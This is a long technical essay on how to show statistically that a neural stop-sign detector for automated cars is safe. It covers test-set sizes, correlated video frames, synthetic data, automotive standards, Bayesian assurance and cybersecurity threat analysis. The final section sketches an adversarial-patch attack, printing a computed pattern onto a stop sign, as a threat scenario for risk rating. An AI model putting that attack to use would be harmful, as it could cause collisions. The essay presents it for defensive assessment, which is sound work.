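| 5 | 208 | 2% |

The team has to choose its row of the table before testing starts. Suppose it plans for 59 cases, sees one miss and then adds 34 more cases to reach the second row. A detector with a recall of just under 95% can now pass with either no misses in 59 cases or one miss in 93, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.5%.

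These formulas apply to recall because the detector either finds each sign or misses it. Mean average precision is not a share of successes, so testing the 0.90 requirement in the BSI use case needs a different calculation, such as repeatedly resampling the test signs and recomputing the score.

Leaving out the margin for sampling error can make a safety estimate wrong even with plenty of data. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) describes a simulated emergency braking system whose detector produced 181,000 data points in 500 runs. The researchers grouped these by distance, estimated the detection probability for each group and calculated how often the car would brake safely. When they used the measured rates without confidence intervals, the calculated range never contained the true safety probability.

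### Thirty frames of one sign

In the invented night test, the component found signs in 2,910 of 3,000 frames, a recall of 97%. If the frames were independent, the exact lower bound would be 96.4%, and the test would support the claim of 95% recall.

Neighbouring video frames are too alike to count as independent tests. *Pack and Detect* (2018) found that the areas containing objects in consecutive frames of 555 videos had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 94.4%.

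Suppose the 3,000 night frames come from 100 approaches with 30 frames each, and nine out of ten misses are followed by another miss. If each frame's result depends only on the one before it, about 13 frames provide as much information about recall as one independent frame. The 3,000 frames are then equivalent to about 230 independent frames with 7 misses. The measured recall is still 97%, but the lower bound drops to 94.4%, so the test no longer supports the claim.

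Testers can avoid most of this problem by counting approaches instead of frames. The car in the example may fail on at most 0.5% of approaches, so by the zero-miss formula it must complete 598 approaches to different signs without a failure. That takes about 3,000 miles of driving at the assumed 200 signs per 1,000 miles. Even with no failures, the 100 approaches in the night test would only show that the car fails on no more than 3% of approaches. Approaches can also depend on one another, for example if the testers recorded all of them on one evening with a dirty lens.

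The same problem affects public datasets. Hawkins uses about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. He doesn't name the dataset, but its size and classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. According to *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023), that benchmark has 51,840 images, and its training images come in tracks of 30, with each track showing a single physical sign. If the whole set follows this pattern, it contains only 1,728 signs, an average of about 40 per class.

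Tracks also make it easy to test a network on signs that were in its training data. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. If a team drew these at random from tracks of 30 images, practically every test image would have near-copies in the training data, and the network could score well by memorising them. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) prevents this in a Slovenian dataset by grouping all images taken within 50 metres of each other and assigning each group entirely to either the training set or the test set.

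### Covering every condition

For bad conditions, Hawkins lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four settings for glare, and three each for ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. These make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. He requires data for each viable combination but does not say how many samples. Showing 95% recall separately in every combination would take at least 59 × 1,728 = 101,952 independent cases, about twice the number of images collected.

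The real gap is much larger, because all 101,952 cases must contain stop signs, while the 52,000 images cover 43 classes. If the classes are balanced, as Hawkins also requires, only about 1,200 images show stop signs, which is less than one per case. Most of those are used for training. The final verification uses a separate dataset, created by people who did not develop the model, but Hawkins does not state its size.

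Counting only "viable" combinations reduces the number, though he does not list the ones he excludes. If glare means low sun, it cannot occur in the dark and is very unlikely in the heaviest rain or fog. Removing those cases leaves 918 combinations and 54,162 samples. But oncoming headlights also cause glare on a wet road at night, so a team that removed "dark with glare" would miss a case it ought to test. A combination should be left out only if it is physically impossible or the car will not drive in it, not just because it is rare.

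Even with all the data, 1,728 separate tests would be of little use as a pass/fail criterion. To pass them all, the detector would have to find all 101,952 signs, and it would need a recall of about 99.9993% to have an even chance of doing so. A detector with a recall just under 95% in every combination would still pass about 80 of the tests by luck, and someone who read only the list of passes would mistake these for conditions in which it works well.

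Pooling reduces the number of cases but changes what the testers can claim. With 236 cases spread evenly, each of the four fog levels gets 59, and each level of every other feature gets at least as many. The testers can then claim a recall of 95% in heavy fog, averaged over the other features, but not in heavy fog at night with a branch in front of the sign. With only 59 cases drawn from ordinary driving, they can claim that recall only as an overall average.

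An experiment by Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, shows how much an average can hide. They tested a current detector on a public driving dataset and counted how many people it found.

| Condition | People found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 23% |

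The pooled figure looks very precise because it is based on nearly 25,000 people, but it gives almost no information about fog at dawn. Herd and colleagues estimate each condition separately and shift estimates based on little data towards a neutral starting value, which raises the 23% to 25%. They treat fog at dawn or dusk as a case for more testing or for restricting the car. The data arguably support a firmer conclusion, because if the 22 cases are independent, recall in these conditions is below 42% with 95% confidence. But several of the 22 people may have appeared in the same image, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures can cluster within a condition. They also warn that with dozens of features, most combinations would have hardly any data.

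### Weighting misses by how often they occur

A test set that covers rare conditions well does not resemble ordinary driving. Hawkins adds verification images at the extremes of his ranges, and combinations of conditions that human drivers find hard, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but plain recall on such a set does not estimate recall on the road.

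To get one, testers have to weight the results by an operational profile, which states how often the car meets each condition. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the overall failure probability as

θ = Σ θᵢ × Opᵢ,

where θᵢ is the failure probability in condition i and Opᵢ is the share of driving in that condition. Suppose the stop-sign detector misses 2% of signs by day, 6% at dusk and 20% at night. If the car drives 80% of the time by day, 15% at dusk and 5% at night, it misses 3.5% overall and meets the 95% target. In winter the shares might be 65%, 15% and 20%. The same detector would then miss 6.2% and fail.

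Zhao and colleagues point out that coverage alone cannot establish the remaining risk. A team can test every condition on its list without knowing how often each one occurs in use. Fixing many faults may also do little to reduce the risk if each would cause a failure only once in thousands of years of use.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the same weighting to much smaller regions. They estimate the probability λ that a network misclassifies a random input:

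λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ.

Here i stands for a small cell of similar inputs, Opᵢ for the probability that an input falls into the cell and λᵢ for the share of inputs in the cell that the network gets wrong. Engineers first divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in one cell should have the same correct label. They estimate Opᵢ from operational data, and they estimate λᵢ by sampling random inputs within each cell and counting the network's errors. They then add up the error rates, weighted by Opᵢ, and combine the uncertainties into an upper bound, which is the overall estimate plus a multiple of its standard deviation.

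In the researchers' worked example, the inputs are points in a square divided into a 250 by 250 grid. The network got 1.8% of the ordinary test points wrong, but the method estimates an error probability of only 0.49%. The published upper bound, at 97.5% confidence, is barely higher than the estimate. The researchers seem to have used the printed variance of 0.000004 as a standard deviation. If that figure is the variance, the upper bound should be about 0.88%.

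A safety engineer should also ask why the estimate is so much lower than the measured error. One possible reason is that many cells contain no labelled data. Dong and colleagues treat the majority of the network's own predictions as correct in these cells, so if the network is wrong throughout a cell, the method records no error. They acknowledge that relying on the majority is a strong assumption and suggest paying people to label the doubtful cells.

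Images have far too many pixels to divide up in this way, so Dong and colleagues first compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test only a random sample of cells. They tried this on a small wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, including stop signs. The method covers only whether the network labels an object correctly. It would have to be extended to cover signs the detector misses, which are the main concern in the stop-sign example. Its most useful contribution to an assurance argument may be its list of assumptions, which includes that the collected data represent actual use and that the errors in the individual estimates are independent.

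### Synthetic rain and German roads

Hawkins found too few images with heavy rain and filled the gap with synthetic ones. He used simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and had people check a random sample of the AI-generated images. Synthetic images make it easier to reach 59 cases in every combination. But the test then supports a claim only about images from that generator, so the team needs a second argument that the detector performs similarly in real rain.

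Zhao and colleagues show how to test that second claim. They compare failure rates from real and simulated driving and accept the simulator if the two differ by less than a chosen tolerance, at a chosen confidence level. In their invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails. After improvements, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%), and the confidence reaches 95%, just enough to pass.

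The team then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a narrow confidence interval, from 2.69% to 2.98%, but this interval describes only the simulator. With a tolerance of 2 points, the real miss rate could still be between about 1% and 5%, and more simulation would not narrow that range. For a car that may miss only 0.5% of signs, a tolerance of 2 points would be useless. A much smaller tolerance would require far more of the real driving that the simulator was supposed to replace.

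Similar scores may also have different causes. *C-DFF* (2026) therefore compares which parts of the scene drive the network's output on matching real and synthetic images. A network might recognise a real stop sign by its lettering and a synthetic one by its unnaturally clean edge. Still, synthetic signs are becoming quite realistic. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) presents 105,500 artificial images of German signs, and classifiers trained on such data scored only 1.2 percentage points lower on real photographs than classifiers trained on real ones. This is good evidence for using synthetic images in training, but in a test with a permitted miss rate of 5%, an unexplained difference of 1.2 points would take up about a quarter of the allowance.

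Fog was the most difficult condition for the sensors in the BSI use case. Hawkins reports a test in which software added increasing haze to the images, and the selected model kept the required mean average precision of 0.90 up to a perturbation of 0.5. He wants to show that the detector is at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, but the test includes no human drivers. It is also unclear what visibility a perturbation of 0.5 represents. If it means that the haze removes half the contrast, a sign 80 metres away would look like this in fog with a visibility of roughly 350 metres. With a visibility of 100 metres, only about 9% of the contrast would remain at that distance. The result might then justify driving in light fog but not in thick fog. Hawkins mentions the option of limiting the system to a certain level of fog, and the haze test could help set that limit once somebody converts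 the scale to metres of visibility.

The images were also taken in Germany, but Hawkins requires signs found on UK roads. His team removed the German signs that do not apply in the UK, and he argues that the camera used for the images performs comparably to the car's and has the same resolution. The stop sign is a red octagon with the word STOP in both countries, but the remaining images still show German streets. The sign usually stands on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in Britain, so it appears in a different part of the image, against different backgrounds and behind different obstacles.

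Test results from Germany may still count as evidence in Britain. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much evidence from one operating domain counts in another. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old domain replace about 120 in the new one. This reduction depends on assumptions made beforehand, including one motivated by adverse scenarios being rarer in the new domain. A team moving from Germany to Britain would have to justify similar assumptions and would still need a British test set.

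### Adding what the test leaves out

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, put a number on such gaps. They start from the probability p that the component misses a stop sign in an image without warning the rest of the car. If p_test is the upper bound on the miss rate from testing and p_OOS is the share of use outside the intended scope, then

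p ≤ p_test × (1 − p_OOS) + p_OOS.

The formula assumes that the component always fails outside its scope, since nobody can test it on a representative sample of everything it was not designed for.

In their example, the target miss rate is p = 0.002, with a confidence of 99.99%, and the test set has 100,000 images of German stop signs. If the car never left its scope, the component would pass with fewer than 149 misses. But the car may cross into France, or the design of German signs may change. If such cases make up 0.05% of use, the miss rate established by testing must be no more than 0.0015.

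Wrong labels make the requirement even stricter. Kläs and colleagues cautiously assume that every wrong label hides a miss, so they add the share of wrong labels, p_lf, to the tested miss rate. With 0.1% wrong labels and no use outside the scope, the limit drops from 149 misses to 64.

The assumption is cautious but not absurd, because a detector often misses the same signs that labellers miss. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 signs and the labellers miss 20 small, distant ones. The detector misses 45 of the 980 labelled signs and 15 of the 20 unlabelled ones. Its measured recall is 95.4%, but its true recall is 94.0%. Hawkins trains his labellers and checks random samples of their boxes, which is sensible. But to support a claim that no more than 0.1% of labels are wrong, the zero-miss formula requires reviewers to check 2,995 randomly chosen labels without finding a fault.

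The permitted miss rate can be higher if the component flags doubtful images, because the car can then slow down or switch to another channel. In the example, the component flags 85 of about 200 misses, which Kläs and colleagues conservatively count as 30%. With 0.05% of use outside the scope and perfect labels, this raises the permitted miss rate from 0.0015 to 0.0021. A GPS check that detects when the car has left Germany raises it further, to 0.0025. Kläs and colleagues advise against including more elaborate detectors of unfamiliar images in the calculation, because there is no representative sample of unfamiliar images to test them on.

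For the stop-sign detector in the running example, assume that 1% of frames fall outside the scope and 1% of labels are wrong. The overall miss rate then stays below 5% only if the tested miss rate is at most 3.0%, so the lower bound on measured recall must be at least 97%. The night test has a lower bound of 96.4%, so it would fail even if all its frames were independent.

The weak point is p_OOS, which Kläs and colleagues say can rarely be derived from statistics alone. Experts have to estimate it, and for strict targets their estimate can determine whether the target is met. If the car may miss at most 0.5% of signs and 0.5% of the signs it encounters are outside the scope, no test result can show that the car meets the target.

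### Using the test set again

A confidence level also assumes that the developers test only once. Suppose a detector has a recall of just under 95%, and its developers retrain it after each failure without improving it. If each test requires 59 fresh cases without a miss, the chance that the detector passes at least once in 20 attempts is about 63%. The developers could correct for this by planning for 20 attempts from the start and requiring 117 fresh cases without a miss in each.

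Testing repeatedly on the same images is worse. Once the developers know which signs the detector missed, they will naturally add similar ones to the training data. The next test shows that they fixed those misses, but gives little evidence of how the detector handles signs that nobody has looked at.

Hawkins's team deals with part of this problem by training many candidate models, choosing one using the internal test data and only then running the independent verification set. However, Hawkins expects several rounds of development, in which the verification results may lead to new data or design changes. After one such round, the verification set has influenced the model and is no longer unseen. The team would need a new set for each round, or at least one that it leaves unused until it has stopped making changes.

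## What a rigorous development process can and cannot show

One rule for developers is to leave the test set unused until development ends, and no one can tell from a recall figure whether they followed it. Developers follow many such rules about how they work and offer the records as evidence. A safety case for the stop-sign detector may therefore contain two different arguments. The first is statistical and rests on how many signs the detector found in a test. The second infers that recall is at least 95% because the team followed a rigorous process. Carmakers have long relied on the second kind of argument for ordinary software, so a supplier will naturally want to extend it to a neural network.

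### Why rigour counts for ordinary code

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe the idea behind ISO 26262 as a "safety assurance principle". Under this principle, if developers work with adequate rigour, the remaining risk from software failures falls to an acceptable level, and nobody has to measure an error rate. The ASIL determines how much rigour is adequate, and the standard lists 83 software methods for achieving it. The cybersecurity assurance levels in ISO/SAE 21434 also grade rigour.

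The principle works well for the line of code that deletes every box with a score below 0.5. An engineer can write down exactly what the code must do and trace that requirement to the hazard of braking for a phantom sign. A second engineer can check the code against the requirement. Testers try scores of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and a coverage tool confirms that these tests ran both the branch that deletes a box and the branch that keeps it. Together, these steps give good reason to believe that the code handles every score correctly, including those nobody tested.

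### What breaks for trained weights

A perception component receives pixels, and nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign that is faded, backlit or half behind a branch, even though the law fixes the sign's shape, colours and lettering. Developers use a training set instead of a specification. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification, because a specification covers every input of a given kind, while a training set is a list of examples that may not be representative.

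Traceability is therefore incomplete. An engineer can trace the hazard of a missed sign to the recall requirement, and from there to a requirement for training images with low sun. The engineer cannot trace that requirement to specific parts of the trained model, because no identifiable group of weights handles images with low sun.

Reviewers can't tell what a neural network does by reading its weights. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification methods for machine learning in the car industry, lists code inspection and structural coverage among the practices that need special treatment for neural networks. Structural coverage loses its meaning because a typical network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so processing a single image can execute practically all of its code. Researchers have proposed replacements such as neuron coverage, which measures how many neurons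 the tests activate. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) objects that many of these criteria have no concrete connection to dependability.

Failed tests also have different implications for a trained network than for a conventional program. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as treating every failed unit test as serious at every ASIL, since developers can correct a program for any input they know it gets wrong. A detector that just meets its 95% target misses 50 of 1,000 test signs. Its developers can retrain it with more images like those 50, but the new network may miss signs that the old one found. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) add in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that training can produce a different network even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

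The same 2017 analysis assessed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units and found that about 40% do not apply to learned components at all. Of the rest, some need adapting and others carry over directly. Fault injection carries over directly because testers can change a network's weights at random and observe the effect. Most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over directly belong to the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller.

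In their 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki considered the lack of a specification and the lack of interpretability separately, and weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If developers can interpret a component but have no specification for it, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. If they have a specification but cannot interpret the component, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods remain usable. The stop-sign network has both problems, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable for it. These shares are only a rough guide to what is lost, because the methods differ in value. For example, a code review is worth more than a rule against reusing variable names.

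Salay and Czarnecki recommend that developers use machine learning only where ordinary programming cannot do the job, and choose the most interpretable type of model that is capable enough. They also recommend writing partial specifications, which are properties that every correct output must have. For the stop-sign detector, one specification could require that shifting the image by a pixel never makes a sign disappear, and another that no detected sign is five metres wide. Such rules help generate test images and catch absurd outputs on the road. But they don't ensure high recall, because a detector that never reports any sign satisfies both.

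### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open

Under ISO/PAS 8800, a supplier still cannot infer a detector's recall from the process used to develop it. ISO says that it cannot give detailed requirements, for either the process or the product, that would ensure a low enough risk. So a supplier can't argue that its detector is safe because it complied with the document. Annex C analyses the gaps that ISO 26262 leaves for machine learning in seven pages, and Annex F discusses what could count as a software unit inside a neural network. Both annexes are informative, which means that they impose no requirements.

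Clause 8.6, about a page long, concerns "the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments". Its title at least indicates that an assurance argument may need both. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, written while ISO/PAS 8800 was still in development, explains how they could fit together. He distinguishes four categories of evidence:

- direct measurements of the failure rate;
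- targeted evaluation of the model's weaknesses, such as whether its errors occur in runs;
- measures that catch errors while the system operates;
- measures taken during design, such as criteria for choosing training data.

In Burton's scheme, evidence from the first two categories has to confirm that the design measures worked. A training set with many night images is a reason to expect good recall at night, and a night test checks that expectation. He also thinks that a measured failure rate will rarely be enough, because testers can sample only a small part of a complex environment. Qualitative reasoning about causes has to supplement it, to keep the remaining "leap of faith" as small as possible. Burton concludes that machine learning, unlike earlier software, will require statistical arguments about the failures that remain.

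### A hazard in a component with no integrity level

Engineers rate some perception components "QM" (quality management) instead of assigning them an ASIL, and may then assume that these components need no further safety analysis. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker Qualcomm, shows how this assumption can be wrong.

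One example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Perception software decides whether the car is on a suitable road. If the car is on a similar road next to the motorway, but the software locates it on the motorway and the driver accepts the offer to go hands-free, the car may compute a wrong path, leave its lane and hit another vehicle. For the ISO 26262 analysis, the engineers rated the possible injuries as severe but probably survivable (S2), the situation as improbable (E2) and the event as normally controllable (C2). These ratings give QM, but an exposure rating one class higher would have given ASIL A.

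Abbaspour and colleagues then assessed the same situation under ISO 21448, which requires further examination of a hazard if severity and controllability are both above zero, regardless of exposure. The hazard therefore required an assessment of the remaining risk, although nothing in the system had broken and ISO 26262 called for no special rigour. They trace the hazard to a possible learning problem in the model. Their analysis was done on paper, and they assume that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit. It shows that a QM rating doesn't rule out a hazard, but it doesn't estimate how often one would lead to a crash.

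The study also shows that a step-by-step derivation can produce an inconsistent target. Abbaspour and colleagues derive a list of illustrative requirements from the hazard. One requirement is that at least 99% of classifications be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another is that the software compute its score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, the minimum rate produces 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The 99% threshold would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, but the same requirement allows only one false classification in that time.

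### What process records do show

Process evidence is better justified as a reason to trust the test. Werling and colleagues observe that machine learning shifts the focus of safety work from the implementation to data and tools. People can still specify, review and trace both, so many established methods remain useful.

A rigorous development process can first show where the data came from. Cheng and colleagues consider a pedestrian detector whose boxes are sometimes too small, and add a step that makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. Their first argument concludes that the enlarged boxes will cover pedestrians on the road, based on two premises: the boxes cover every labelled pedestrian in the training data, and the training data faithfully represent the road. When the researchers translated the argument into logic and checked it with a theorem prover, the conclusion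 did not follow, because no premise stated that the labels cover the actual pedestrians. Records of how people drew and checked the labels can supply this missing claim, but a test report can't, because the tests rely on the labels being correct.

A reviewer also needs to know that the test set was independent. Access logs can show who opened the test images and when, and records of where images were taken can show whether the same signs appear in the training data.

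The development tools also matter, because faults in the long chain of libraries and scripts behind a model can affect its accuracy, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) warn in *TIGARS*, a British and Japanese project on autonomous vehicles. A fault in the evaluation script is just as serious. If the script silently skips images it cannot read and most of these are very dark, the measured recall at night will be too high. The project recommends static analysis, which finds errors in code without running it, and formal methods for checking how training data were processed. Much of this software is written in Python, for which Bloomfield and colleagues found no suitable formally based tools, so they suggest rewriting safety-critical parts in another language if necessary. Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in tools and development frameworks.

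Finally, developers have to test the version that ships. They often round a network's weights to fewer digits so that it runs faster on the car's computer, and this may change which signs it finds, as a different confidence threshold would. Comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, can show whether the tested and shipped versions are identical. ISO 26262 requires a test environment as close as possible to the target environment, and Salay and Czarnecki think this requirement may matter even more for machine learning than for ordinary code.

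Process work can also reveal conditions missing from the test set. If nobody thought to include stop signs held by road workers, testing on the existing images will not expose the omission, but a careful hazard analysis might.

### Combining process and test results

Bayesian inference can combine evidence from the development process with test results. Before the test, an assessor assigns probabilities to possible miss rates, then updates them with the results. But few people can justify a complete prior distribution, and its exact shape strongly affects the conclusion when the test contains few misses.

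Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues introduced in 2011 for software-based systems, requires the assessor to justify only a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 2%". Many distributions are consistent with that statement. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the method updates all of them and takes the worst result. Strigini and Povyakalo proposed in 2013 that the initial confidence be drawn from process evidence, and *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to neural networks.

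Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the miss rate is at most ε. After n independent tests without a miss, the confidence that the miss rate is at most p, where p is larger than ε, is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

This is the simplest case of a theorem proved in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019). In the worst case, every good detector has a miss rate of exactly ε, the highest that still counts as good, and every bad detector has a miss rate barely above p, just enough to count as bad. Good detectors are then as unlikely as possible to pass the test without a miss, and bad detectors are as likely as possible to do so.

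For the stop-sign detector, p is 5%. If ε is 2%, a detector that barely qualifies as good (missing 2% of signs) has a 30% chance of finding all 59 signs, and one that barely qualifies as bad (missing 5%) has a 4.8% chance. The table shows the consequences.

| Prior confidence θ | Confidence after 59 tests without a miss | Tests without a miss needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 166 |
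| 0.5 | 86% | 95 |
| 0.75 | 95% | 60 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 25 |

These percentages are probabilities that the claim is true, unlike the confidence level of the classical 59-case test. Process evidence alone adds nothing to the assessor's initial judgement, since with no tests the formula returns θ. Testing also cannot support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has given no reason to expect anything better.

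For a whole vehicle, an assessor's prior confidence in its safety strongly affects how much test driving is needed. Zhao, Robu and colleagues ask how far cars must drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. The classical calculation gives 275 million miles. If an assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 10% confident of this, 476 million miles are needed.

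Even a good detector will often miss at least one sign during the test. The theorem covers that case too, but the assessor must then state the best miss rate that any detector could achieve. Suppose θ is 0.9 and the detector misses one of 93 signs. Confidence is still about 95% if the best achievable rate is 0.1%, but drops to 67% if it is 0.01%. After a miss, the worst case is that every good detector is nearly perfect, because such a detector would hardly ever miss a sign. Evidence that some signs are impossible to detect therefore raises confidence in this case.

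The assessor also needs to know whether each error was a miss or a false alarm. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) extend the method to classifiers that can make both kinds of error. They show that records that don't distinguish between the two can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

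### Doubts about the test itself

The formula assumes that the test was sound, and process records can measurably raise confidence by supporting that assumption. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the test would pass any detector, for instance because test images had leaked into the training data. With θ at 0.5, confidence after 59 tests without a miss falls from 86% to 78%. If good records reduce the chance of such a flaw to 0.5%, confidence rises to 85%.

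Running more tests doesn't remove the doubt. If there is a 5% chance that the test is flawed, 300 tests without a miss would leave confidence at only 51%. A detector with a 2% miss rate would almost never find 300 signs in a row, so a perfect score suggests that the test is flawed.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds a similar effect when an assessor suspects that the tests depend on one another. If the other evidence is weak, further successful runs can eventually reduce confidence. However, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) proves that doubts about independence sometimes make little difference to the result. Which case applies depends on what the assessor can justify before testing. Records of where and when the team collected each image are an obvious starting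 point for that justification.

### What could justify the prior confidence

Some of the prior confidence in the vehicle as a whole can come from conventional engineering. In their road-testing study, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify in the usual way. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the journal version, also finds large benefits where the design supports strong expectations of safety before road testing. This confidence does not support a claim about the stop-sign network's recall, because the subsystem does not help the network find signs.

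Zhao and colleagues work through one approach for neural networks, which uses robustness verification. For a given image, a verification tool proves that the network's answer stays the same under any sufficiently small change. In their simplified example, all possible inputs lie on a line and are equally likely. The proofs cover stretches of the line around known inputs, and ε is the share left uncovered. The assessor reduces θ because the tool might be faulty or a neighbouring input might have a different correct label.

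Images are a much harder case. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels in three colours has 1,200 values. A proof that allows each value to change by up to two brightness levels out of 256 covers about one part in 10²⁰⁵¹ of all possible patches. Real photographs occupy only a tiny region of that space, but nobody can say what share of the region the proofs cover. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that robustness around individual inputs provides no evidence that the system as a whole is robust. The cell-based method of Dong and colleagues addresses the problem by compressing the images first, but this requires further assumptions.

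Zhao, Banks and colleagues divide a network's error into three parts: error that no classifier could avoid, error due to the chosen type of network and error due to imperfect training. They connect each part to stages of development. This helps to explain why a good process should reduce errors, but not by how much, and they acknowledge that linking most development activities to an error rate is an open challenge. They write that relying on expert judgement and experience with similar networks seems inevitable. Herd and colleagues caution that priors based on these can be subjective.

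A supplier's track record would be the most natural source for an estimate of θ. Suppose a supplier has built 20 detectors with the same process, and 18 later proved to have miss rates of at most 2%. This suggests a θ of 0.9, but with only 20 detectors, the true success rate could be as low as 72%. The estimate also assumes that the new detector is comparable to the old ones, though the supplier has probably changed the network, the cameras or the training data since. Even this argument from process depends on tests, because someone had to measure the earlier detectors' miss rates.

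Results from the developers' own test images could also support θ, provided that the assessor does not count the same images again in n.

None of these sources gives a firm figure, so it seems better to work backwards from how much prior confidence the argument needs. With 59 tests without a miss, the 95% recall claim needs a θ of about 0.75. With 166, a θ of 0.1 is enough, so here the supplier can make up for a doubtful prior with roughly a hundred more tests. The limit on missed signs takes more testing to show. If the car may fail on at most 0.5% of approaches and ε is 0.2%, a θ of 0.9 requires 249 approaches without a failure, and a θ of 0.1 requires 1,708. At 200 signs per 1,000 miles, those approaches take about 1,250 and 8,500 miles of driving.

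## What the automotive cybersecurity standards cover

Test results apply to a car on the road only if it runs the network the team tested, with the same confidence threshold, on images that nobody has altered. Cybersecurity engineers are responsible for protecting these conditions, and they work with ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155. Both require companies to identify possible attacks on a vehicle's electronics and manage the risks, but neither explains how to test a neural network.

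### The standard and the cybersecurity case

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), applies to the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles, including their components, interfaces and spare parts. It does not apply to prototypes or to systems that a company began developing before August 2021 and has not modified since. The requirements cover a system's whole life, from concept to decommissioning. Servers outside the car, such as those that send updates, are out of scope, though a company may include them in its analysis.

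Nearly all the requirements concern what people in the company do. The company must write a cybersecurity policy, submit its rules to an independent audit and agree with each supplier on how to divide the work. It must also analyse threats, derive requirements from the analysis, check that the product meets them and keep looking for new vulnerabilities until support for the product ends. The standard doesn't prescribe any technology, so the supplier of the stop-sign detector need not encrypt the camera's images or train the network on signs with patches. This is sensible because attacks change faster than cars, but it also means that the supplier can't look up which defence would be good enough.

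The results go into a cybersecurity case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are not unreasonable. Mohamad (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems*, notes that carmakers can draw on their experience with safety cases, but should do so cautiously because the two fields differ. He developed a method that divides the top claim by asset, meaning anything of value that an attacker might target. Security experts at a large carmaker found that the method suited the way their company works, but this doesn't show whether it helps find more threats. For the stop-sign detector, the case would have a branch for each identified asset, such as the model file or the camera images, but would omit any asset that nobody had identified.

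### A threat analysis for the stop-sign detector

Engineers identify the assets and rate the risks in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). They start with the item, which is the set of components that carry out a vehicle function. Here the function is stopping at stop signs, and the item includes the camera, the computer, the tracker, the planner and the brakes. A supplier that makes only the perception component must rely on assumptions about the rest of the item.

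The team then lists the assets and the properties worth protecting, usually confidentiality, integrity and availability. For this car, the assets might include the camera images, the network's weights file, the confidence threshold and the list of detected signs that goes to the tracker. The threshold matters because someone could lower recall by raising it, without changing the network.

A damage scenario describes the harm to a road user. In this example, the car drives past a stop sign and hits a cyclist. Engineers rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy, using the severity classes of ISO 26262 for safety. Since the cyclist could die, the safety impact is "severe", the highest rating.

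Next, the team writes threat scenarios, which state how damage to an asset could lead to the collision, and attack paths, which list the steps an attacker would take. To attack the detector with a patch, someone could download a similar network, compute a pattern that makes that network miss stop signs, print the pattern on weatherproof film and stick it on a sign. The team rates the feasibility of each path from very low to high and combines it with the impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. Companies may choose how to combine them, and in the invented company here, a severe impact gives a risk of 2 if feasibility is very low, 3 if low, 4 if medium and 5 if high.

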